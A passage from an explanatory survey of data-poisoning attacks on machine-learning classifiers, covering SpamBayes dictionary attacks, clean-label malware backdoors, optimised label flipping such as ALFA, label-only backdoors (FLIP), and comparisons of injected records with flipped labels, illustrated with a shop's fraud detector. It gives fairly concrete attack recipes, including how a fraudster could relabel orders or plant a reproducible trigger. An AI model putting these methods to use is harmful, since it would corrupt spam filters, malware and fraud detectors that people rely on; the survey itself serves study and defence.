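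| Census records, income above $50,000 | small | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |

The large networks were more accurate on clean data and were harmed more by the attack in every comparison. This fits the explanation for F-Secure's targeted result, since a larger network can learn a separate rule for a small group. Outside the attacked groups, error rose by at most 2.9 points on average at α = 1, and by about 1.4 points or less in all but one case.

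These are the worst groups, and the damage to an average group would be smaller. The attacker also used the victim's network design to form the clusters. When the researchers formed them with a different network, the damage to the five worst photograph groups at α = 1 fell from 61.6 points to 15.7. So an attacker doesn't need the victim's training data, but the attack does much less damage without knowledge of the victim's model.

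Optimising the features of the added records helped only in some cases. On ten groups of faces at α = 1, mislabelled records without optimisation raised the small network's error by 8.4 points. Optimising them with a fast approximation to the bilevel gradient raised it by 15.5 points. A more exact approximation raised it by 38.6 points, but took 5.4 hours per attack instead of 40 seconds. On the large network, the fast version raised the error by 18.2 points, less than the 23.5 points without optimisation, and the more exact version was too slow to run. Mislabelled copies of ordinary records may therefore be the more practical attack on large networks.

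Jagielski and colleagues also prove that a learning algorithm cannot avoid this weakness if it decides the answer for each group of records from that group alone. If n records fall into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k records. An attacker who adds at most n/k records can therefore make it more likely than not that the trained model differs from the clean one, because the algorithm cannot distinguish the genuine half of a contradictory group from the false half. Real networks only partly behave like this, and even with two false records for every genuine one, no group's accuracy fell to zero. The proof also doesn't cover a defender who has people check the data.

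### When someone else assigns the label

The bilevel attack and the subpopulation attack assume that the attacker chooses the label. Biggio and colleagues call this assumption an important practical limitation and give the example of a spam filter, where an attacker can send any message but users decide whether it is spam. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) makes the same objection to most backdoor research, because human annotators or a trusted process often supply the labels.

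Nelson and colleagues had already built this restriction into their attack on SpamBayes, which always trains on the attacker's emails as spam. The attacker writes the body of each email but has little control over its header. The attack works because of how SpamBayes scores words. Before some smoothing for rare words, the spam score of a word w is

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)),

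where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. A score near 1 counts as evidence of spam.

Suppose the set has 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and a word appears in 18 of the legitimate emails and 2 of the spam emails. Its score is 0.10. If the attacker sends 101 emails that contain the word, its score rises to about 0.85, and it becomes evidence of spam in every legitimate email that contains it. A common word, found in 900 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails, also starts at 0.10 but rises only to about 0.18. The attacker therefore gains most from words that are individually rare, and can raise the scores of nearly all of them at once by putting a whole dictionary into each email.

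In the experiments, the attacker's emails contained 90,000 common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When these emails made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail as either spam or "unsure". A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in real emails.

The researchers also tested a targeted version, in which a company wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words they expect in the bid, such as the competitor's name and products. In a test on 20 target emails, adding 300 attack emails to a training set of 5,000 changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, even when the attacker guessed only 30% of the words. The 300 emails equal 6% of the original training set, although the paper gives the figure as 16%.

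The "spam" label hardly hinders this attacker, because they want legitimate mail to look like spam. It would seriously hinder a spammer who wanted the filter to let advertisements through, because they would need the filter to train on their emails as legitimate. Nelson and colleagues note that attack emails trained on as legitimate could make more powerful attacks possible.

Malware authors want a classifier to accept malicious files, but antivirus engines normally label such files correctly. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a backdoor attack that avoids this problem. The attacker adds a trigger made of particular feature values to harmless programs, then submits them to the platforms from which security companies collect training data. The engines correctly label the programs benign, and the attacker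 later puts the same trigger into malware so that the classifier will accept it.

The researchers chose the trigger using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushes a model's prediction towards either class. In one strategy, they picked influential features and gave them values that the model did not strongly associate with either class, because a modest number of new records could change how the model classified those values. In another, they copied combinations of values that already occur in harmless programs, so that the added files would blend in.

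The main tests used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious, and 2,351 features per program. The table shows what percentage of the malware containing the trigger the poisoned classifier still detected. It covers only malware that the clean classifier had detected, so the starting point is 100%. "Editable features" means the attacker could change only features that a real tool can alter without breaking the file.

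| Classifier | Attacker's control | Poison as share of training set | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees), Windows | any 8 features | 1% (6,000 files) | under 3% |
| Neural network, Windows | any 32 features | 1% | 5% |
| LightGBM, Windows | 17 editable features | 1% | 56% |
| Neural network, Windows | 17 editable features | 1% | 41% |
| Random forest, PDF files | 30 editable features | 1.5% | 21% |
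| Linear SVM, Android apps | 30 editable features | 2% | 43% |

An attacker with free choice of features could make LightGBM miss more than half of the marked malware with only 1,500 files (0.25%), while its accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed. The more realistic attacker did much worse, though doubling the poison to 2% brought their results on LightGBM close to those of the unrestricted attacker at 1%. The blending strategy was weaker still. With 17 editable features and 1% poison, LightGBM still detected 83% of marked malware.

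An attacker also cannot use every file. Severi and colleagues tried to add the trigger to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. Some attempts failed, mostly because the program was already larger than the file size the trigger required. Every harmless program that received the trigger kept its benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the malware that received it still worked. The researchers estimate that an attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless programs and 47% of the malware found on such platforms.

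An attacker who cannot control the labels can therefore use only certain records, and each one tends to be less effective. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) explains that a correctly labelled example already fits its label without the trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes the trigger as competing with the genuine features of the class. A harmless program already looks harmless, so the trigger adds little to help the classifier predict its label. In a malicious program mislabelled as harmless, the trigger may be the only feature that explains the label.

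In logistic regression, a record's pull on the model's score is f(x) − y, the predicted probability minus the label. If a classifier gives a harmless program a 2% probability of being malicious, the program's pull with its correct label, 0, is 0.02. If the attacker could give the label 0 to a malicious program that the classifier rates at 98%, that program's pull would be 0.98, or 49 times as much.

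The pull is strong when the label contradicts the prediction, even if the label is correct. Order 7 looked like fraud, but the attacker paid for it, so its label was correct. If the detector had put the risk of non-payment at 90%, the order would have pulled with a force of 0.90. A customer can add as many of these surprising labels as they can afford, as long as the shop accepts the orders. A malware author has to find harmless programs that look malicious, or malicious ones that the antivirus engines miss.

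Poisoned examples with correct labels are harder to detect than mislabelled ones. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* gives the example of a hateful tweet labelled "no hate speech", which would make anyone inspecting the data suspicious. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker but stealthier than those with wrong labels.

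## How label flipping works

An attacker who flips labels can choose which labels to change but cannot design the records themselves. Random flips usually do little harm until they cover a large share of the training set, but well-chosen flips can do serious harm even when they cover only a few percent of it.

### Random flips

Suppose a share p of the shop's past orders of some kind went unpaid. Someone then flips every label in the training set with probability η, in either direction. The share of these orders labelled "not paid" becomes

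p′ = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η,

which rearranges to

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½).

The flips move the share closer to one half but cannot push it past that point unless η is above 50%. If 90% of large orders from new accounts went unpaid and someone flips 20% of the labels, about 74% of those orders are still labeled "not paid". A model that has plenty of records and follows the majority label will make the same decisions as before.

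An attacker at the shop would flip labels only from "not paid" to "paid". Even then, if they picked unpaid orders at random, they would have to flip more than 44% of them to change that group's majority label.

Real training sets are finite, so random flips cluster in some places by chance and do harm sooner than this. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, measured how many flips reduce an SVM to guessing, which means a 50% error rate on their balanced test sets. They used 200 training records from each of ten public data sets. With a straight boundary, the SVM reached that error rate when 37% to 47% of the labels were randomly flipped, depending on the data set. With the curved boundary of an RBF kernel, the range was 7% to 42%. The 7% figure is misleadingly low, because on that data set the RBF classifier was wrong at least 35% of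 the time before anyone flipped a label.

### Choosing labels to damage an SVM

Flipping the labels of records far from the classifier's boundary does more damage than flipping those near it. The classifier had high confidence in the original labels of the distant records, so the boundary has to move a long way to fit the new ones. Flipping the labels closest to the boundary works worse than flipping at random, because those records were already ambiguous and an SVM tolerates some errors there. The table gives the share of labels that Xiao, Xiao and Eckert had to flip to reach 50% error, as a range over the ten data sets.

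| Labels flipped | Straight boundary | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 37–47% | 7–42% |
| nearest the boundary first | 52–83% | 37–84% |
| furthest from the boundary first | 17–46% | 4–32% |
| chosen by optimisation (ALFA) | 17–44% | 2–22% |

Biggio and colleagues had already used distance in their 2011 attack. According to Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, that attack gave confidently classified records a higher chance of being flipped. It also drew a second boundary at random and favoured flips that would turn the classifier towards it, so that the flips reinforced each other. The attacker repeated this many times and kept the set of flips that caused the most errors.

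Xiao, Xiao and Eckert stated the attacker's problem formally. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 if not. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise Σ V(y, f_z(x)) over the test records, by choosing z,

where f_z is the classifier that results from training on the flipped labels, V is the loss, and the total cost Σ cᵢzᵢ may not exceed a budget C. The costs cᵢ allow some labels to be more expensive to change than others. At the shop, for example, settling a €40 invoice costs the attacker less than settling one for €600. The experiments set every cost to 1, so C was simply the number of flips.

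Choosing which labels to flip is a bilevel problem, like the one for injected records. An attacker can follow the gradient to change an injected record's features in small steps, but can't do this with a label, which is either one class or the other. Trying every combination is infeasible even for small training sets, since there are about 7 × 10³⁰ ways to pick 20 labels out of 300. The researchers started such a search on a 12-core workstation and stopped it after a month.

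Their approximation, ALFA, looks for a set of labels that the original classifier fits badly but a new classifier could fit well. If such a set exists, training on it will produce a classifier far from the original. The method temporarily allows fractional flips, so that a record can count as, say, 30% flipped, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the flips fixed and train an SVM on the partly flipped labels.
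2. Keep that SVM fixed and reassign the flips, within the budget, to the labels whose loss is lowest under the new SVM compared with the original one.

The solution converges after five to ten rounds, and the attacker then flips the labels with the largest fractions. This took about three seconds for 300 records.

In one test on 100 artificial records in a parabolic pattern, 20 flips chosen by ALFA raised an RBF classifier's error from 5.1% to 40.8%, while 20 random flips raised it to 9.4%. With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed fewer flips than the simpler strategies. With a straight boundary and 200 records, flipping the furthest records first took fewer flips than ALFA on four of the ten data sets, although Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write that ALFA needed fewer for both kinds of boundary. An attacker may therefore not need the optimisation against a simple model.

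In 2015 the two groups combined their methods and added new ones, this time tuning the SVMs properly and using 500 records from each of five data sets. With 20% of labels flipped, the optimised attacks raised the error close to 50%, while random, nearest-first and furthest-first flipping barely raised it to 30%. The most damaging method, called correlated clusters, built sets of flips by trial and error, retraining the classifier to test each change. It found combinations of flips that did more harm together than their separate effects would suggest, but it was much slower than ALFA.

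The RBF kernel was often the more vulnerable one in these experiments. F-Secure found the opposite when it added false records in an availability attack. Flipped records may do more damage to a curved boundary because they already lie where genuine inputs are common, so even a small region of wrong answers affects many genuine inputs. The studies used different data and settings, so this comparison is rough. All of these attackers also knew the complete training set and the learning algorithm, and the training sets had a few hundred records, so the error rates are weak evidence of how a modern detector trained on millions would perform.

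### Scoring every possible flip

ALFA chooses which labels to flip once, before training. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi) studies an attacker who chooses again at every training step. The attack takes place in distributed training, where many participants compute updates from their own data and a server averages them. Because the attacker only has to plan one step ahead, it is easy to find exactly which labels to flip.

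For logistic regression, each step starts from the gradient

g = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where N is the number of records in the current batch. Training then moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, −g. Flipping a label changes yᵢ by exactly 1, so it adds or subtracts xᵢ/N. The attacker wants the resulting gradient to agree as little as possible with the honest one, and measures agreement by the dot product of the two. Flipping label i lowers that product by sᵢ/N, where

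sᵢ = (1 − 2yᵢ)(g · xᵢ).

The effects of several flips add up, so the attacker doesn't have to search through combinations. They compute and sort the scores, then flip the labels with the highest positive ones until the budget runs out. With more than two classes, they first find the most harmful wrong label for each record, then rank the records the same way.

Four orders are enough to follow the calculation. Each has two features: the amount, in hundreds of euros above or below €300, and the account's age, coded as 1 if new and −1 if old. At the start of training, all parameters are zero, so the model assigns every order a 50% risk of non-payment.

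| Order | Amount | Account | Label | g · x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (€200) | −1 | −1 | paid | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| B (€100) | −2 | −1 | paid | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C (€600) | 3 | 1 | not paid | −2.125 | 2.125 |
| D (€400) | 1 | 1 | paid | −0.875 | −0.875 |

The honest gradient is (−0.625, −0.25), so training would raise both parameters and the detector would start to treat large orders and new accounts as risky. The dot product of this gradient with itself is 0.453. Order C has the highest score. Flipping it to "paid" changes the training gradient to (0.125, 0) and lowers its dot product with the honest gradient by 2.125/4, to −0.078. Training now moves the detector slightly towards treating large orders as safe. Flipping D would help the shop, because D is a paid order that looks risky and the false label "not paid" would strengthen the pattern the detector should learn.

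### Wider access or more flips

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi split the attacker's budget into two parts. Write access k is the share of the batch whose labels the attacker can change, and the local budget b is the maximum share of those labels that they may change. The product kb is the largest share of the whole batch that the attacker can mislabel. An annotator who mislabels everything on a short list has a small k and a b of 100%. A dishonest support employee who can open any order but dares to alter only a few has a large k and a small b.

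In the example, suppose the attacker can flip one of the four labels, so kb is 25%. The last column shows their expected score, averaged over every set of orders they might control.

| Orders the attacker can write | k | b | Average score of the best flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 25% | 100% | 1.13 |
| two | 50% | 50% | 1.71 |
| all four | 100% | 25% | 2.13 |

For a given kb, the number of false labels is the same, but a larger k gives the attacker access to more records to choose from. In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's experiment with handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a larger k often did more damage than a larger b for the same kb. When k was small, raising b hardly affected accuracy.

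They also ran the attack on all ten MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, against logistic regression and a two-layer neural network. Chosen flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and flipping 5% of labels was enough to cause measurable damage. The attack still worked on the neural network when the server replaced the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, which are supposed to limit the influence of extreme updates.

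The greedy rule is optimal only for one step of softmax regression (logistic regression for any number of classes) with plain averaging, and it does not guarantee the worst model at the end of training. It also assumes that the attacker sees the model's parameters and gradients at every step and can choose new flips each time. Someone corrupting the shop's database can't see the model, and can't change the flips once the shop takes its snapshot for training. The researchers suggest training a surrogate on the records the attacker controls when the real model isn't visible, but they expect this to work less well and did not test it.

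### The fewest flips that change one prediction

An attacker may want to change a classifier's answer for only one input, such as a fraudulent order or a loan application. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) asked how many labels the attacker must flip to do this to a linear classifier. They assumed that the attacker knows the classifier has a straight boundary but knows nothing about how the victim trains it.

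They define the answer as the smallest number of flips for which some straight boundary fits every label in the altered set and gives the chosen input the label the attacker wants. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, so they bound the number from above and below.

For the upper bound, they add many copies of the chosen input to the training set, all with the label the attacker wants, and train a classifier. The copies make the classifier almost certain to give that label. They then count the original records that it gets wrong. If the attacker flipped exactly those labels, this classifier would fit the altered set perfectly, so the minimum number of flips cannot be higher than that count. The copies are used only to find the flips, and the attacker never inserts them into the victim's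 data.

The lower bound comes from dividing the training set into small parts, finding the exact minimum for each part and adding the results. A boundary that works for the whole set also works for each part, so the sum can't exceed the true minimum.

In the most striking case, the tool found that flipping two labels among about 1,400 handwritten digits made it possible to classify a particular 0 as a 4. The next table gives averages for six of the fifteen data sets. The last column shows how often a classifier trained on the flipped labels actually gave the attacker's answer.

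| Data | Training records | Flips (upper bound) | Share of labels | Attack worked after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 4s and 0s | 1,404 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Printed letters D and O | 1,335 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Census records | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Photographs of pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 1,390 | 13% | 98% |
| Tweets (word counts) | 18,000 | 4,256 | 24% | 100% |
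| Loan applications | 11,200 | 3,548 | 32% | 93% |

The small numbers in the first rows are less alarming than they look, because they show only that a boundary with the desired answer exists. The victim's training algorithm can produce a different boundary, and for the digits it usually did.

The large numbers may overstate how many labels an attacker must flip. The definition requires the boundary to fit every label, so on noisy data the count includes records that no straight boundary could fit. Another method, IP-Relabel, which requires knowledge of the victim's model, found sets averaging 216 flips for the same tweets, and these worked a little over half the time. The lower bounds are too low to show how many flips are needed, averaging less than one on eleven of the fifteen data sets. An organisation can therefore use the tool to learn that a particular prediction depends on a few labels,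 but rarely to confirm that a prediction is safe.

### Damage to a rare class

An attacker can also target a whole class. If the class is rare, this takes few flips, and overall accuracy may barely change. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small neural network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Of about 9,600 clips, 84% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. He relabelled randomly chosen truck clips in the training set as "car". With 48 flips, 0.5% of all labels, the network classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, on average over three runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack.

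The attack is hard to notice mainly because a small class has little effect on overall accuracy. If a class makes up a share β of the test set, and the attack affects only that class, accuracy cannot fall by more than β, even if the model gets the whole class wrong. For trucks the limit is 2.7 percentage points. If 1% of the shop's orders go unpaid, a detector that accepts every order is still 99% accurate. Staff would notice the failure only if they checked the error rate for unpaid orders separately.

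The 0.5% figure also understates how much the attack required. The training set held only about 182 truck clips, so 48 flips changed 26% of them. As in the subpopulation attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, the number of flips should be judged against the size of the targeted group.

Some of Dahme's results are hard to reconcile. He reports that the clean network almost never classified trucks as cars. If it classified most trucks correctly, misclassifying 95.7% of them after poisoning should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but he reports no loss. The clean network may already have mistaken trucks for other vehicles, such as buses, or the poisoned network may have improved on other classes by chance. He also lists a run with 192 flipped truck labels, more than there are truck clips in the training set. Doubling and quadrupling the number of flips made almost no difference to the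 truck errors.

In a second experiment, Dahme tried to create a backdoor by marking the relabelled clips with a trigger, a white square in the corner of the spectrogram (the picture of the sound that the network receives). But the network called 94.87% of trucks cars whether or not they carried the square, because the flips had already destroyed its ability to recognise trucks. That percentage equals 37 out of 39, so the test set probably contained very few trucks.

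### A backdoor made of labels alone

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels in a training set. Researchers had long assumed that the attacker had to put the trigger into some training records, since a model could hardly learn to react to a pattern missing from its training data. The paper's method, FLIP, has three steps.

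1. On their own computer, the attacker trains a model with an ordinary backdoor. They copy images of one class, such as trucks, add the trigger to the copies and label them "deer". They save this model's parameters at many points during training.
2. The attacker goes back to the clean images and looks for labels that would push a model along the same path. Starting from a saved set of parameters θₖ, they compare two training steps. One uses the images with the trigger and leads to θₖ₊₁. The other uses only clean images with adjustable labels and leads to φₖ₊₁. They adjust the labels to reduce the distance ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖², and repeat this from many saved points.
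3. The adjusted labels are mixtures, such as 60% truck and 40% deer, but an annotator can submit only one class. So the attacker ranks the images by how strongly the mixture favours a wrong class over the right one, and flips the labels at the top of the list.

If the distance in the second step were zero throughout, training on clean images with false labels would reproduce the backdoored model exactly. In practice the match is imperfect, but the backdoor still works. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, flipping 1,000 labels (2%) made the victim's model classify 99.4% of images with the trigger as the attacker's class. Its accuracy on normal images fell by 1.8 percentage points.

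The victim's model can react to a trigger it has never seen because some ordinary images contain traces of similar patterns. The trigger in this experiment was a faint set of waves across the whole picture. If the attacker relabels photographs with a little of this texture as deer, the network can learn to associate the texture with deer, and the trigger contains the same texture in a stronger form. Jha and colleagues tested this idea directly by flipping the labels of the images that most resembled the trigger. FLIP worked better and reduced accuracy less, so resemblance to the trigger is only part of what makes a label worth flipping.

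Preparing the attack takes far more effort than flipping the labels. The researchers trained 50 backdoored models for each attack and ran the second step 25 times. They first assumed that the attacker had the training images and knew the design of the victim's network, then found that the attack still worked when they relaxed these assumptions.

Jha and colleagues also attacked distillation, a training method in which a "student" model learns from labels that a "teacher" model assigns. Defenders had regarded distillation as a protection because an ordinary backdoor in the teacher does not reach the student if the student's images are clean. In their test, such a backdoor worked 99.8% of the time in the teacher and 0.2% of the time in the student. When the attacker designed the teacher's labels with a version of FLIP, the student acquired the backdoor. This version can skip the rounding in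 the third step because a teacher may give mixed labels.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the experiment with 1,500 flips (3%) and got 99.7% success, close to the published 99.8%. With three other pairs of classes, success ranged from 94% to 99%. In the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on truck images, and 1,209 of the false labels were "deer". FLIP does not require the flips to be concentrated this way, and the rest were scattered over other classes.

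CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of each class, so the attack mislabelled about 26% of the trucks, the same share as in Dahme's experiment. But this network kept most of its ability to recognise ordinary trucks, because trucks make up a tenth of the test set and overall accuracy fell by only about three points. So mislabelling a quarter of a class does not normally stop a network from recognising that class. Dahme's trucks may have been more vulnerable because there were so few of them and so many cars.

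The number of labels needed depends on the trigger. When Dey and Islam used a small patch in one corner of the image instead of waves, the attack succeeded only 32.4% of the time with 1,500 flipped labels. The original paper reported 99.9% for the same kind of patch, but it placed patches in all four corners, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Attackers who can design their own trigger can flip fewer labels. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes a method that generates triggers a model can learn from very few examples and reports successful attacks with as little as 0.1% of the data poisoned.

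An attacker can also use a combination of features that already occurs in the data as the trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes earlier work by Chen and colleagues on images with several labels each, in which the trigger was a particular set of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker falsified the labels of training images that contained all of them. The attacker cannot easily add such a trigger to a new photograph and has to wait for a scene that contains it. But if someone changed the labels of a shop's past unpaid orders that combined gift wrapping, a parcel locker and a delivery note, any customer could reproduce the combination on the order form.

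## What one injected record does compared with one flipped label

Suppose ten past orders from day-old accounts to one parcel locker all went unpaid, and the detector gives each new order of this kind the label that most of the old ones have. An attacker who wants the next one accepted can add similar paid orders or get some of the ten relabelled "paid". The attacker would need to add eleven paid orders to outnumber the ten unpaid ones, but flipping six labels would be enough, since that leaves six paid and four unpaid.

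A flip counts twice because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If u similar orders have the label "not paid" and v have the label "paid", and u is at least as large as v, the attacker needs

u − v + 1 injected records, or ⌊(u − v)/2⌋ + 1 flips,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

The two methods start out almost level and then diverge:

| False records or labels | Share unpaid after injection | Share unpaid after flipping |
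|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 90% |
| 3 | 77% | 70% |
| 6 | 63% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% |
| 11 | 48% | (no labels left to flip) |

Each flip lowers the share of unpaid orders by ten percentage points. An injected order also makes the group larger, so each injection changes the share by less than the one before.

The factor of two depends on the majority rule, which a real shop might not use. Losing the goods usually costs more than turning away a customer, so the shop might reject any order whose estimated risk is 20% or more. Write t for that threshold, and suppose u of n similar orders went unpaid. A fraudster who wants the next such order accepted needs more than u − tn flips or more than (u − tn)/t injected paid orders. One flip therefore has the same effect as 1/t injected orders, a ratio that rises as the shop lowers its threshold. If there are ten similar orders, all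 unpaid, and the threshold is 20%, the fraudster needs nine flips or 41 injected orders. For an attacker who wants the shop to reject good customers, the ratio is 1/(1 − t), which falls as the threshold falls and is only 1.25 at 20%.

### A flip as one deletion and one insertion

Flipping the label of order 5 in the six-order example has the same result as deleting the unpaid order and inserting a paid one with the same amount, address and account age. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) measures the size of an attack by counting the records that appear in the clean set or the poisoned set but not in both, so an injection counts as one change and a flip as two. A certificate that covers 20 changes therefore covers 20 injections but only ten flips.

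An attacker who injects a copy of order 5 labeled "paid" leaves the original, labeled "unpaid", in place. The training set then contains two identical orders with opposite labels, which the shop could notice. Flipping the label on order 5 doesn't create this contradiction, because it changes the original record instead of adding a second one.

Some learning algorithms ignore contradictory pairs of records, so adding the same features once with each label never changes the result. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, point out that an attacker needs to inject two copies of a record with the opposite label to imitate one flip against such an algorithm. One copy cancels the original, and the other replaces it.

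### The same comparison in logistic regression

The same reasoning applies to the gradient in logistic regression, where each record contributes (p − y)x and p is the model's current risk estimate for that record. Flipping an unpaid order's label from 1 to 0 changes the sum by exactly x, whatever p is. Injecting a copy labelled 0 adds only px, because the original still contributes (p − 1)x.

| Current risk p | Original's contribution | Change from one flip | Change from one injected copy | Copies needed to match a flip |
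|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1x | x | 0.9x | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5x | x | 0.5x | 2 |
| 0.2 | −0.8x | x | 0.2x | 5 |

When the model gives the unpaid order's true label a probability of p = 0.9, it already fits the order well. The order then has little effect on the parameters, so removing it gains the attacker little. At p = 0.5, the true label affects the parameters as much as the false one would, but in the opposite direction, so a flip has twice the effect of an injected copy with the false label.

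This first-order estimate gives the push on the parameters before they have moved, and it is reasonable for one record in a large training set. With many false records, p falls as the model learns from them, and each further injected copy pushes less. The same happens with the ten orders at the parcel locker. The first injection had about nine tenths the effect of the first flip, but changing the majority took nearly twice as many injections as flips.

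### Choosing the features

All these injected records were copies of stored ones. But an attacker who injects a record, unlike one who flips a label, can choose the record's features as well as its label.

In logistic regression, a record with larger feature values has a larger effect on the model's weights. Suppose a model without a constant term computes a nonpayment risk of p = 0.9 for an unpaid order. Injecting a paid order whose feature values are all about 9% larger has the same effect as flipping the original order's label. At p = 0.5, the values have to be twice as large. If the attacker triples the values of the p = 0.9 order, the computed risk rises to 0.999, and injecting one such order labeled as paid has the same effect as three flips.

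The shop can remove much of this advantage by rescaling its data. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi scaled every image to the same length in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*. When all images have the same length, an injected record can never push the model harder than a flip can. It can still push the model in a direction more useful to the attacker, by combining features that no stored record combines.

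El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe the difference with four sets of gradients, each contained in the one before:

1. Any list of numbers, which a dishonest participant in distributed training can send directly to the server.
2. The gradients that some input could produce, even an impossible one such as an image with negative brightness.
3. The gradients that a valid input with a valid label could produce.
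4. The gradients that the inputs already in the training set could produce with any valid labels.

An attacker who injects data is limited to set 3, and one who flips labels to set 4. With two classes and k labels to change, the attacker has at most 2ᵏ combinations to choose from, while someone who designs a record can adjust it almost continuously. However, these sets describe only what a record contributes once it is in the training set. They leave out the honest contribution that a flip removes, so they don't show that an injected record always does more damage than a flip.

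Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested how close injected data can come to set 1, where the attacker sends gradients directly. At each training step, their attacker computes a harmful gradient, then searches for images and labels that would produce a similar one. The search method comes from privacy research, where attackers use it to reconstruct people's training images from the gradients they send. A solution must exist in that case because a real image produced the gradient, but a harmful gradient may not correspond to any image. Each CIFAR-10 image also has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the number of parameters in a typical network.

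When the attacker sent gradients directly, 1% of the contributions was enough to reduce a small image classifier to guessing, with all three kinds of harmful gradient tested. Images made to imitate those gradients were less reliable. At 1%, images imitating two of the three kinds only slowed training slightly. The third kind, "Little is Enough", shifts the average honest gradient by an amount small enough to blend in with normal variation. Images imitating it made training diverge in three of four runs.

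That result was for plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each update, the attack did not make the model useless. At 1% poison, the best validation accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 67.1% without an attack. At 20%, it was 62.1%, and training took 22 passes through the data to reach it instead of four.

This attacker sees the model's parameters and adds new images at every training step, which a shop's customer can't do. The experiment's result is therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of injection than to a forecast for the shop.

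When El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested their chosen flips on servers that used a median or trimmed mean, the flips did almost as much damage as sending "Little is Enough" gradients directly. So an attacker confined to set 4 may be at less of a disadvantage than one would expect from the nested sets. But the gradient attack in this comparison used a fixed strength, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues tuned theirs to do the most damage. Neither paper compares designed records with flipped labels.

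### The need to look like a real record

An attacker benefits from choosing a record's features only if the organisation accepts the record. Bouaziz and colleagues compared three limits on what their attacker could add. The loosest allowed any numbers as pixel values, the next allowed only valid images, and the tightest allowed only images very close to a real one. The attack became less effective with each tighter limit.

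Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the attacker decide how much damage to trade for a lower risk of detection. They studied regression, where the model predicts a number such as a loan's interest rate. Their attacker maximises

αL − (1 − α)R,

where L is the poisoned model's error on clean data, R is the risk of detection, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. To calculate R, they take the clean model's line and move it up and down by the typical size of its errors. R is small when the poisoned records lie near either of the two shifted lines, where they are wrong by a normal amount. At α = 1, the attacker ignores detection and places records far from the genuine ones. At lower values, the poisoned records move closer to the genuine ones and the model's error without any defence is smaller.

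The researchers argue that an attacker can make up for this by poisoning more records. That is cheap with the industrial sensors they consider, but a shop customer has to pay for each additional order.

The shop's detector also limits the attacker, because it rejects the orders that would add the most to the gradient, and rejected orders never enter the training set. If the detector rejects every order with a risk of 20% or more, each accepted order adds less than 0.2x to the gradient, so the attacker needs more than five of them to match one flip of an order with similar features.

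A record with a flipped label has already been through these checks and its features are genuine, so only the label can reveal the attack. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi compared gradient sizes on scaled data and found that the attacker's were between 0.04% and 2.8% larger on average than those of honest participants. A filter that looks for unusually large gradients would have little difference to detect.

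### Corrupted labels and corrupted examples in learning theory

Theorists studied false training data long before anyone called it poisoning. Most of this work uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It asks whether an algorithm can, with high probability, learn a rule with a small error from a limited number of labelled examples. Researchers then added different kinds of corruption at a rate η:

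- **Random label noise** (Angluin and Laird, 1988): chance flips each label independently with probability η, which is below one half.
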